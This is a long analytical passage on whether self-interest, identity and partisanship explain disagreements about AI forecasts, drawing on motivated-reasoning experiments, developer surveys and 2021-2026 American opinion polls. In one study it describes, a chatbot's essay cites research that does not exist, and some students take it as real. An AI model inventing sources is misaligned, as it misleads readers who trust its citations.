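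If high confidence means about 95%, then 16 out of 17 is almost exactly what a well-calibrated forecaster should get. But getting an easy prediction right is little evidence of skill, and most people who expected AGI by 2030 would also have bet against it arriving in 2025. Other predictions are too vague to score fairly. Marcus counted all seven of his predictions for 2024 as correct, including "modest lasting corporate adoption", which could describe a wide range of outcomes. A simple check for vagueness is to ask whether the same events could have supported the opposite prediction.

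His broader message has fared worse than his lists. He published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, and less than four months later the best score on the MATH benchmark rose from 7% to 50%. Readers who took the title as a forecast of slow progress were badly misled, though nobody has scored it because it was not a dated prediction.

### Choosing which predictions to score

Anyone can make either camp look foolish by choosing the right examples. The State of AI Report, an annual review, publishes about ten predictions each year and grades all of them the next. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, so both an admirer and a critic could find plenty of accurate examples to quote. Publishing the whole list prevents this kind of selection, but the report grades itself, and the totals alone don't show whether its predictions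 were well calibrated. A 48% success rate would be about right for forecasts made with 50% confidence but far too low for forecasts made with 90%.

A collection of memorable predictions will tend to make scepticism look wiser than it was, because famous enthusiasts leave more quotable failed predictions than ordinary doubters do. People remember Hinton's remark about radiologists because it was striking and turned out to be wrong, but few remember the researcher who called MATH pointless, since that remark was made in private.

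Deadlines bias the scores in the other direction. XPT forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win Olympiad gold, so that question could be settled in 2025 only because AI succeeded. Had it failed, the question would still be open and the superforecasters would have received no credit yet. Without this question, the ratio in favour of the experts falls from 65:1 to about 17:1, even assuming the other three outcomes were independent. A prediction that something won't happen before 2032 can fail at any time but cannot succeed until 2032, so early tallies tend to make sceptics look worse than final ones will.

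The choice of benchmarks also matters. Researchers mostly build tests with answers that a computer can check automatically, which makes the tasks easier to train for. In Steinhardt's contest, AI progressed more slowly than forecast on only one benchmark, which measured whether a program still works when someone has tampered with its input. Driverless cars and medical software need that kind of reliability more than skill at competition mathematics. This may be one reason forecasters could underestimate test scores and overestimate how soon machines would take over people's jobs.

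## From 2023: testing whether money, careers and identity explain the views

After the extinction statement of May 2023, people on both sides increasingly attributed their opponents' views to self-interest. Some critics said AI companies play down danger to avoid regulation, and others said the companies exaggerate it to make their products sound powerful. Some accused safety researchers of raising alarm to attract grants. People who expect AGI soon said academics and programmers doubt that it is near because it threatens skills they spent years acquiring.

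People in all of these groups do have something at stake, but they have stakes in both directions:

| Group | Possible gain from making AI sound powerful or dangerous | Possible gain from playing it down |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investment, customers, rules that burden smaller competitors | Less regulation and a better public image |
| Safety researchers | Donations, jobs, a sense of importance | Acceptance by mainstream colleagues |
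| Academic AI researchers | Grants and attention for their field | Protection for the methods their careers rest on |
| Programmers | A reputation for keeping up with new tools | Pay and status for skills machines lack |

An opponent can find a motive for any belief in the table. One can test such an accusation by reversing the belief and seeing whether the accusation still works. If a company can be accused of advertising when it warns of danger and of dodging regulation when it offers reassurance, its self-interest is not evidence about the danger. The same accusations would work just as well in an argument about nuclear war or climate change, because they contain no information about AI.

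Motives matter when we rely on someone's word. Suppose a company says its new model is dangerous. If it would say this about 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, the statement triples the odds that the model is dangerous. If it would say this about 90% of both, because the claim attracts investors, the statement doesn't change the odds. Discovering such a motive gives us reason to disregard the statement, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. The statement would be evidence of safety only if the company made it more often about safe models than about dangerous ones.

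By the same reasoning, people deserve more attention when they say something that goes against their interests or loyalties. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, note that a liberal news outlet may gain credibility with conservatives by criticising a Democrat. A safety researcher who lowers her estimate of the risk, or a programmer who admits that AI now does most of his job, should likewise gain credibility.

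### Moving apart without bias

People can respond very differently to the same evidence without being biased. Suppose two readers each give a 50% chance that AI will do most programming by 2030. A company then announces a record score on a coding test. One reader thinks such announcements are a sign of real progress, while the other thinks companies publicise test scores most eagerly when their products aren't selling.

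| | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the announcement | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of such an announcement if the forecast is right | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of such an announcement if the forecast is wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Belief after the announcement | 80% | 40% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the new belief as pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), where p is the old belief and a and b are the two chances in the middle rows. The readers started with the same belief, saw the same announcement and ended 40 percentage points apart. At least one of them is wrong about the company, but this gap could arise without either of them wanting a particular answer.

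People can also have good reason to trust a source more when it agrees with them. Suppose a believer gives a forecast an 80% chance of being correct and a sceptic gives it 20%. Both think an analyst is equally likely to be reliable, meaning always right, or unreliable, meaning right half the time. The analyst then announces that the forecast is correct. The believer should now be 62% confident that the analyst is reliable, and the sceptic only 29%. Bayes' rule requires them to judge the analyst by their own prior opinions if they have no other way to check, even though this looks like confirmation bias. The sceptic should still become more confident in the forecast, moving from 20% to 43%.

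*Reasoning about climate change* makes the same argument about real sources. When a report contradicts much of what a person knows, the most likely explanation may be that the report is unreliable. Tests for politically motivated reasoning therefore have to account for people's earlier beliefs.

Druckman and McGrath apply this to American opinion on climate change. They argue that most of the evidence many researchers took to show that Republicans reject the scientific consensus to protect their beliefs fits equally well with people who want the truth but don't trust climate scientists. Even people whose views shift away from a message may be reasoning sensibly, if they think the speaker is well informed but has interests opposed to their own. Researchers sometimes infer a hidden motive because participants distrust a source that the researchers themselves trust. People arguing about AI do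 the same when they treat a benchmark or a company's report as conclusive and assume that anyone it doesn't persuade must be in denial.

The political scientist Andrew Little, in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021), analyzes one natural mathematical model of belief. He shows that for every person with a motive to believe something, there is a possible unbiased person with different prior beliefs who would reach the same conclusions after both see the same evidence, whatever it is.

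Suppose, for example, that the evidence a programmer has seen supports a 20% chance that AI will leave his job alone, or odds of 1:4. Wishful thinking makes him multiply the odds by four each time he estimates them, so he reports 50%. A colleague with no such wish also starts at 50%. Both then see evidence that should triple the odds. The programmer goes from 1:4 to 3:4, multiplies by four and arrives at 3:1, or 75%. His colleague goes from 1:1 to 3:1, which is also 75%. Nobody could tell from how they responded to the evidence which of them was thinking wishfully.

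Little concludes that comparing how the two camps react to the same evidence cannot reveal a motive, and that a person accused of having one cannot clear themselves by showing that their reaction is consistent with Bayes' rule.

### Experiments that can detect a motive

Researchers have found several ways around this problem. One is to give people information that an unbiased person would have no reason to believe or disbelieve. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked participants factual questions and had them give median answers, which they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them that the right answer was either higher or lower than theirs. Since they had considered the two equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust the source more or less. If they trusted it more when its message suited their politics,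 something other than their prior beliefs must have caused this. Thaler found this pattern on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

The method would work well for studying views about AI. An experimenter could ask programmers to estimate what share of a set of coding tasks a model had completed, tell each one at random that the true figure was higher or lower than their median estimate, and compare how much they believed each message. If they were protecting the worth of their skills, they would be more likely to believe that the figure was lower.

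Another approach is to change people's goals and see whether their conclusions change. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Toby Bolsen and colleagues on a 2007 American energy law. Some participants were told they would have to justify their party affiliation, some that they would have to justify their position on the law, and some were told neither. Those who had to justify their position ignored which party had endorsed the law. Without that instruction, people supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. This is better evidence of a motive, because only the goal differed between the groups. But participants may also have given answers that favored their party without believing them.

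Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the order of information to test for motivated reasoning. An unbiased person should reach the same conclusion from the same facts, whatever their order. If a motive affects how people read the facts, it should have more effect when they acquire it before reading them.

In Little and Nunnari's first study, participants learned which party's politicians supported a real ballot proposition, either before or after reading reasons for and against it. The endorsements influenced participants more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, but the order made no difference. Participants seem to have treated their party's support as information about the proposition. The second study mentioned no parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who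 learned their side only after reading the information, those told to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those told to argue against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

The experiment suggests that arguing for a position biases people more than belonging to a group does. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If the same holds for AI, people who defend a position on podcasts and in public debates are more prone to it too, whichever position they defend. However, the experiment's participants argued once about a ballot proposition, while people who argue about AI for a living mostly chose their side because they already believed in it.

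### Does skill with numbers make bias worse?

Many people in the AI debate are very good with numbers, so it matters whether such people reason more honestly or only defend their side more skilfully. The best-known evidence for the second possibility comes from a 2013 experiment by Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numerical ability and then a table of results from an invented study, which was about a skin cream for some participants and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others.

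The table was easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share where crime increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The correct comparison is between the shares in the last column, which participants had to work out for themselves, and it favours gun control. Someone who looks only at the largest number will instead think that gun control raises crime. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

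Highly numerate people did much better than others when the table was about skin cream. When it was about guns, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate people. Kahan and colleagues concluded that the most numerate people had used their ability selectively, to reach the result their side preferred.

Kahan and colleagues also explained why intelligent people might do this. An ordinary citizen's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on crime, so the citizen loses nothing by being wrong, but can lose trust, reputation and even work by disagreeing with friends. An engineer with a private opinion about when AGI will arrive is in a similar position. They stress, though, that few factual questions become signs of group loyalty in this way, and that on all the others, people who understand science better use that understanding to get closer to the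 truth.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the central result. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 people in Western Europe on immigration policy. They reported reproducing the effect, but not the surprising part of the original finding, which was greater polarisation among the most numerate.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) made the most thorough attempt, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They count one independent success, six failures (including Connor and colleagues) and three mixed results. Supporters of the original finding had objected to some of the failures. A post on the website Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether one of them was a convincing test, and two of the original researchers blamed small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues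 therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of those two researchers had agreed was suitable, and tested five political subjects with the original numbers.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numerical ability helped them by the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers was 19 points for the less numerate half of participants and only 2 points for the more numerate half.

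Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's beliefs with what Bayes' rule required and found that more analytical people came closer to the correct answer. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found moderate evidence that numerical ability has no effect on bias towards one's own side.

These results therefore give little support to the idea that technical people are simply better at fooling themselves. But identity still had a 9.3-point effect, which fell only to 8.1 points when Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for participants' prior beliefs. Technical ability seems to make people more accurate without removing the influence of group loyalty. All of these experiments concerned ordinary political disputes, so they show only what could happen in arguments about AI.

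### Beliefs about machines and ratings of their work

One study was directly about AI. In November 2025, Cun, Ren and colleagues, in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked students at a Chinese university to rate the reasoning in two texts, one by a Baidu chatbot and one by a student, about why Chinese children lack critical thinking. The chatbot's text was clearly organised but cited research that did not exist. The student's was livelier but opinionated and loosely argued.

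In the first part of the study, 129 students rated the texts out of five and explained their ratings. Those who had heard a lecture on logical argument gave the chatbot's text an average of 3.46 and the student's 3.78. The others gave averages of 3.56 and 4.20. Nobody had told the students which text was which, but at least 90% guessed correctly. Students who preferred the human text tended to call the chatbot illogical and overlook the gaps in the human argument. Those who preferred the chatbot's text tended to believe that its made-up research was real.

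In the second part, Cun and colleagues used a 23-item questionnaire to measure 233 volunteers' opinions of AI writing. Opinions about AI's logic best predicted which text a student preferred. They conclude that people's beliefs about whether machines can reason influence how they judge what machines write.

The study shows only a correlation. Cun and colleagues measured beliefs about AI but did not change them, so a student's dislike of this text might have shaped the questionnaire answers. A student might also have learned from experience that chatbots invent references, in which case giving this text a low mark was good judgment. The direction of the correlation is also in doubt. In the published averages, students who preferred the chatbot's text scored 3.46 on the scale for AI's logic, while those who preferred the human text scored 3.76. This is the opposite of what the conclusion implies,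 unless the groups or the scale are mislabelled in the paper.

One participant wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one." Cun and colleagues interpret the remark as a sign of inner conflict. It also shows that this participant's expectations did not determine their verdict.

A better experiment would ask everyone to rate the same text, labeled at random as the work of a person or a machine. Any difference in the ratings would then come from the label. That difference still would not prove a motive, because readers who can't easily judge a text for themselves have reason to use what they know about its author.

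Students who used AI often were more positive about it. Cun and colleagues suggest that using AI improves attitudes toward it, which is possible, but people who already like a tool also use it more.

### Programmers and the worth of their skills

If people doubt AI to protect their professional standing, programmers should be especially likely to doubt it, because AI has changed their work more than most people's. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier, and only 33% trusted it. The most experienced developers were the most distrustful. Over the same year, the share of developers who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%.

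The doubters' age and status fit the accusation of self-interest, because experienced programmers have more to lose. But they are also better at spotting mistakes. The most common complaint in the survey, made by 66% of developers, was about answers that were "almost right, but not quite", as one would expect from people who check the code. 64% did not see AI as a threat to their jobs. They may have been reassuring themselves, or been right about the tools they had. The survey measured opinions at one moment, so it cannot separate these explanations.

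In January 2026 the software company Sonar published a survey of more than 1,100 developers in which 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly. Only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from this message. As with the AI companies' claims, that is a reason to want other evidence, not to believe the opposite. "Not fully" trusting code is also only mild distrust, and a careful programmer would say the same about a colleague's code.

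Distrusting AI's current output is also different from doubting its future. A programmer can check every line an AI tool produces and still expect AI to replace programmers by 2030. None of these surveys can establish whether developers discount forecasts of transformative AI, or why they would.

METR's trial of experienced programmers is more informative, because it compared beliefs with measurements. The programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People protecting the value of their own skills would have underestimated AI's help instead. The volunteers may have been unusually favorable to AI, and the trial gave them no reason to fear for their jobs, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that programmers habitually underrate the tools.

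Some evidence does suggest that careers and identity affect views of AI. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers which occupations machines would automate last, they most often named their own kind of work. By 2026 programming was among the kinds of work AI had changed most, so their answer looks both flattering and mistaken, though full automation is a much higher standard than writing most of the code. Ekaterina Jussupow and colleagues reported in 2022 that medical students and doctors who felt AI threatened their professional identity were more resistant to it. This was again a correlation, and the study measured willingness to accept AI, not beliefs about what it could do.

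To show that threatened status causes disbelief, an experimenter would have to vary the threat. The experimenter could randomly assign programmers to read that employers will pay either more or less for their skills as AI improves. If those who read "less" then judged the same AI-written code more harshly, even though both groups were paid for accurate judgments, that would be real evidence that the threat causes disbelief.

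### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives an account of how a person's position affects belief that depends less on what they stand to gain. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles, he found that the people most certain of the missiles' accuracy were one step away from those who produced the accuracy figures. They supported the missile programme and used its figures without having made them. The people who produced the figures were less certain, because they knew about the assumptions and awkward test results behind them. Those further out, who were hostile to the programme or committed to a rival weapon, were also less certain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because the middle group forms a dip on a graph with uncertainty on the vertical axis.

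Applied to AI, this would mean that researchers who train and test models have the most doubts about what a test score means. Managers, investors and policy advisers who rely on the scores would be more confident in them, while researchers committed to other methods would distrust them. The idea explains why someone who knows a technology well may sound less sure of it than someone who has only read about it, even when both are honest.

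The pattern does not hold everywhere. In a 2005 study of climate modellers, Myanna Lahsen argued that people who build a model can become too attached to it, so scientists who work with observations are sometimes better judges of its faults. Researchers at AI companies have a similar attachment to their models and also a financial stake.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, allows a rough check because its members come from several professions. In the panel's first results, published in November 2025, the institute reported no systematic differences among the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people working in industry and policy specialists. One would expect such differences if closeness to the technology strongly shaped people's views.

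But this is not a direct test of MacKenzie's certainty trough, which concerns how certain people are. Two groups can give the same median date while one gives a far wider range around it. Profession is also a poor measure of distance from the technology, since "industry" includes both people who train models and people who sell them. A fair test would be to ask forecasters what part they play in building or evaluating AI systems, and compare the widths of their ranges.

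LEAP's result is more informative about careers. University economists and technology company employees have very different stakes in AI, yet the two groups' forecasts did not differ systematically. Experts on the panel still disagreed enormously, as the forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems showed, so most of that disagreement must be within professions. Career interests could still influence individuals, but knowing someone's profession helps little in predicting their forecast.

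### Group identity among believers and sceptics

Community membership may influence these views more than profession does. In 2025 a critic within effective altruism argued that belief in AGI by 2030 was mainly a social phenomenon. The critic said that ten years earlier, someone who thought little about AGI because global poverty seemed more important could have led a university group or represented the movement in public, but would no longer fit in. The critic also thought members had been ready to believe in early AGI since Kurzweil's books, whatever the evidence, and tended to ignore or attack those who disagreed.

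The critic's argument about evidence is weak. The critic claimed that the case for AGI by 2030 was better in 2015, when fifteen years remained, than in 2025, when only five did. Another member replied that the 2025 case should fairly be compared with the 2015 case for AGI by 2020, since both forecasts cover five years, and that by this standard the evidence had become much stronger. Having less time left does make any fixed date less likely, but AI systems had also improved since 2015.

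The change in social norms also has two possible explanations. Pressure to conform may have grown, or members may have changed their priorities as evidence accumulated. AI researchers outside the movement also brought their forecasts forward in 2023, so group pressure among effective altruists can't be the whole explanation. But those researchers' median date was still 2047, so outside opinion doesn't account for confidence in 2030 either.

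XPT provides some evidence of a group effect. Its most concerned participants overestimated how worried the others were, as you would expect of people who mostly talk to others who agree with them. However, this doesn't show that they misjudged the risk itself.

A group can also become overconfident even if no one in it is protecting an identity or trying to please others. Suppose a newcomer gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, then meets ten people who believe in it. The newcomer reasonably treats one informed person's belief as weak evidence, enough to multiply the odds by 1.5. If all ten reached their views independently, the odds would grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the newcomer should move to 86.5%. If all ten believe it because they read the same essay, they amount to roughly one source, so the newcomer should move only to 14% and would be far too confident after counting them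 as ten.

The same thing can happen in a laboratory where nobody takes AGI seriously. Ten colleagues who dismiss the idea may all have picked up the attitude from one supervisor, or from the history of the AI winters. The eye-rolling Shane Legg remembers from conferences was a social penalty for belief at least as strong as any that effective altruists later imposed on doubt. Anyone who explains short timelines by social pressure has to allow that it might also explain long ones.

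A more useful difference between groups is whether they revise their views when events contradict them. The critic predicted that believers might avoid admitting a mistake in 2030 by calling whatever system then exists AGI, postponing the date by a few years, or saying that AGI would have arrived if activists had not delayed it. Sceptics can avoid admitting mistakes too, by raising the standard for intelligence after each AI success or by predicting only that something won't happen before a distant date. Members of either camp can rule out these evasions by writing down now what they will count as AGI, when they expect it and what result would change their minds.

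## 2021 to 2026: public attitudes and the change of sides between the American parties

Political parties are far larger groups than the effective altruists, and in the United States they have changed sides over AI since 2021. The clearest evidence is a yearly survey question that Pew Research Center (2026) broke down by party. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the share who were more concerned, counting independents with the party they lean towards:

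| Year | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | 37% |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | 38% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | 52% |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | 51% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | 52% |

Concern rose by about the same amount in both parties between the 2022 survey, taken two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey eight months later. After that it rose ten points among Democrats and fell ten among Republicans, so the national figure hardly changed. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans. It changed little among moderates in both parties.

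The parties also switched places in their expectations about jobs. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought so.

A change in the question's wording probably does not explain the reversal. The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, and later versions dropped the description (Pew Research Center, 2026). But both parties' figures were the same in 2022 as in 2021.

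Concern about AI is closer to an expectation about outcomes than to one about capability. People can be concerned because they think AI is powerful, or because they think companies are forcing a bad product on everyone. The series therefore doesn't show that Democrats have come to see AI as less capable. Their answers about jobs suggest the opposite, although some people expect employers to replace workers with machines that do the work badly.

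### Why the parties moved in opposite directions

If everyone had seen the same evidence about AI and interpreted it the same way, concern should have moved in the same direction in both parties, as it did in 2023. Something that differs between the parties must explain the changes they did not share.

Party leaders are one possible cause of the switch. Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, has promoted data centers and opposed slowing AI down. Bernie Sanders, the best-known politician on the American left, proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. People at the ends of the political spectrum tend to follow politics closely, so they would be the first to learn where their side stands.

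An October 2026 poll for ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos fits this explanation. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. The full report, reprinted by the news site The Pulse of NH, adds that 80% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. But many people have no strong lead from their party to follow. Scripps News reported a September poll in which only about half of the people in each party thought their own party would handle AI better.

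People may also have changed their minds for a good reason, since how well AI turns out depends partly on who regulates it. A Democrat who trusted the Biden administration to regulate AI and doesn't trust Trump's should be more concerned than before, even if the technology is the same, and a Republican may reason the other way round. The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Democratic concern did not move between the surveys of August 2023 and August 2024 and rose only afterwards. But Republican concern had already fallen four points by August 2024, though some of that could be chance.

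Trust in companies explains less of the change of sides. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year. This was the largest drop of any political group, although Republicans remained the most trusting. Their concern about AI did not rise over roughly the same period.

Finally, the parties' membership may have changed. If each party had 100 members in 2023, 46 Democrats and 59 Republicans would have been more concerned than excited. If ten concerned Republicans then became Democrats and ten unconcerned Democrats became Republicans, the figures would be 56 and 49, exactly the 2026 results, without anyone changing their mind about AI. That much switching, sorted so neatly by views of AI, is very unlikely in three years, but a smaller amount could explain part of the change. The published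 figures can't separate these explanations because they compare each party's members at the time of each survey rather than following individuals. Trust can also lead unbiased people to different views, as in the earlier example of two readers who draw opposite conclusions from one company announcement.

### Questions about control and extinction

Polls differ on which party is more worried about the worst outcomes from AI. In a Fox News survey of 1,004 registered voters at the start of March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The share was 58% among Republicans, 61% among MAGA supporters and 63% among very conservative voters. Fox News gives no figure for Democrats, but the share among voters who were not Republicans must have been below 52%. Since MAGA supporters are the most likely to follow Trump's lead, this result fits badly with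 the idea that voters simply copy their leaders.

Other polls found more worry among Democrats. YouGov asked in early 2026 whether people feared that any technology would end the human race. In mid-September the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the answers by 2024 vote. The ABC poll in October included a question about the risk of human extinction.

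| Poll | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, March | Extremely or very concerned that AI will take control | Not given | 58% | 52% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% | 41% |
| Politico, September (by 2024 vote) | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 63% |
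| ABC News, October | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 40% | 24% | 33% |

The Fox and ABC polls were taken seven months apart, and Fox interviewed registered voters while ABC's sample covered all adults. Their questions also differed. Losing control is not the same as extinction, and a person can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely. The dates probably don't fully explain the different results, because YouGov found Democrats more worried at about the time of the Fox poll, though its question also covered nuclear weapons and all other human inventions.

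The gap between left and right also depends on which level of perceived risk is used as the cut-off. In the Politico poll, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The difference came mostly from the next answer, a "significant" risk, which 26% of voters on the left and 17% on the right chose. The sides differed more over pausing AI development, which 58% on the left and 44% on the right supported.

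Public responses vary more between questions than between parties. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely. The International Business Times headline *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) gives a far higher figure. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps people think politicians can do nothing about extinction, but many may never have considered the question before being polled.

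A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September found that opinions about AI did not closely follow party or age (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most people worried that AI models would harm humans of their own accord. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. Expecting job losses may cause the wider pessimism, or people who dislike AI may expect the worst of it on every subject.

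### Is AI moving too fast?

Majorities in both parties think AI is developing too quickly, but the gap between them may be growing. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans held this view. In July, YouGov found 68% and 56%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago found 76% and 54%.

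The July figures are probably lower in both parties because about a tenth of respondents chose none of the three speeds, while almost everyone chose one in the other two polls. Between May and September, the Democratic figure hardly changed and the Republican figure fell by 14 points. But different organisations ran those two polls, so differences in method may explain some of the fall.

The parties still agree on much. Labow found that similar shares of each wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about protecting the environment and competing with other countries. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from an earlier survey that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

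The parties now look much further apart on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. A writer could therefore present Americans as divided over AI by quoting this question, or as united by quoting the one about human control.

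### Age, income and use

Party is not the best predictor of what people expect from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed largely the same Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these results from the second round, when it asked 1,320 people about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years:

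| Group | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 15% | 41% |
| Republicans | 22% | 36% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 9% | 54% |
| Used it many times or almost daily | 29% | 29% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 11% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 21% | 30% |

The share expecting a negative effect differed by 25 points between non-users and heavy users, but by only five points between the parties. In the first round, the gap between non-users and heavy users was only 12 points, partly because more non-users were unsure.

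Using AI doesn't reliably make people like it, though. Adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to be heavy users (37% against 21%), but they were also much more negative about AI. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, even as they became more familiar with it.

Polls differ on whether young people are especially worried about AI's effect on jobs, though they might dislike AI because it threatens careers they have barely begun. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called Generation Z the most pessimistic generation about jobs. CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Gallup found that 75% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59. In the Annenberg survey's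 second round, the young differed most from the old over the environment, which 67% of adults under 30 and 35% of those over 65 expected AI to harm.

People with lower incomes worry more about AI and find it less useful. In the Fox poll, 59% of voters in households earning under $50,000 worried about AI taking control, compared with 52% of all voters, and 61% of these lower-income voters did not find AI useful in daily life. Among women without a college degree, 63% did not find it useful, while 66% of men under 45 did. The poll doesn't establish why, but people in office jobs have more tasks that a chatbot can help with, so the difference may have more to do with work than with attitudes.

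### Data centers and the midterm elections

In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters sided against data-center development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, which seemed to settle what Americans thought of the AI boom. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that exit polls also found big majorities against building data centers in voters' own communities.

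However, opposition to data centers is a poor measure of beliefs about AI. Between Annenberg's two rounds of interviews, four months apart, the share of people who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Most respondents took part in both rounds, so many of them came to oppose local data centers without becoming more pessimistic about AI.

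Opponents of data centers gave mostly local reasons. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby, 10% the cost of electricity and water, and 13% distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents were more likely to favor Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This correlation predates the election and doesn't show that data centers changed anyone's vote.

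A post-election poll suggests that AI changed few votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1% of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. Respondents nevertheless placed AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, had heard voters complain less about any particular use of AI than about a world that was changing too fast for them to control. Voters with that complaint may or may not believe forecasts of AGI.

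### Experts and the public

The public expects less of AI than experts do, in both senses. It thinks AI will take longer to develop and will do less good. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to the experts and superforecasters on its LEAP panel and to members of the public. The results come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

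| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Think AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Think AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

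The institute also asked experts, superforecasters and the public how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Levels 9 and 10 are close to the definition of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10, and superforecasters gave almost 32%. The public's ratings were lower. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

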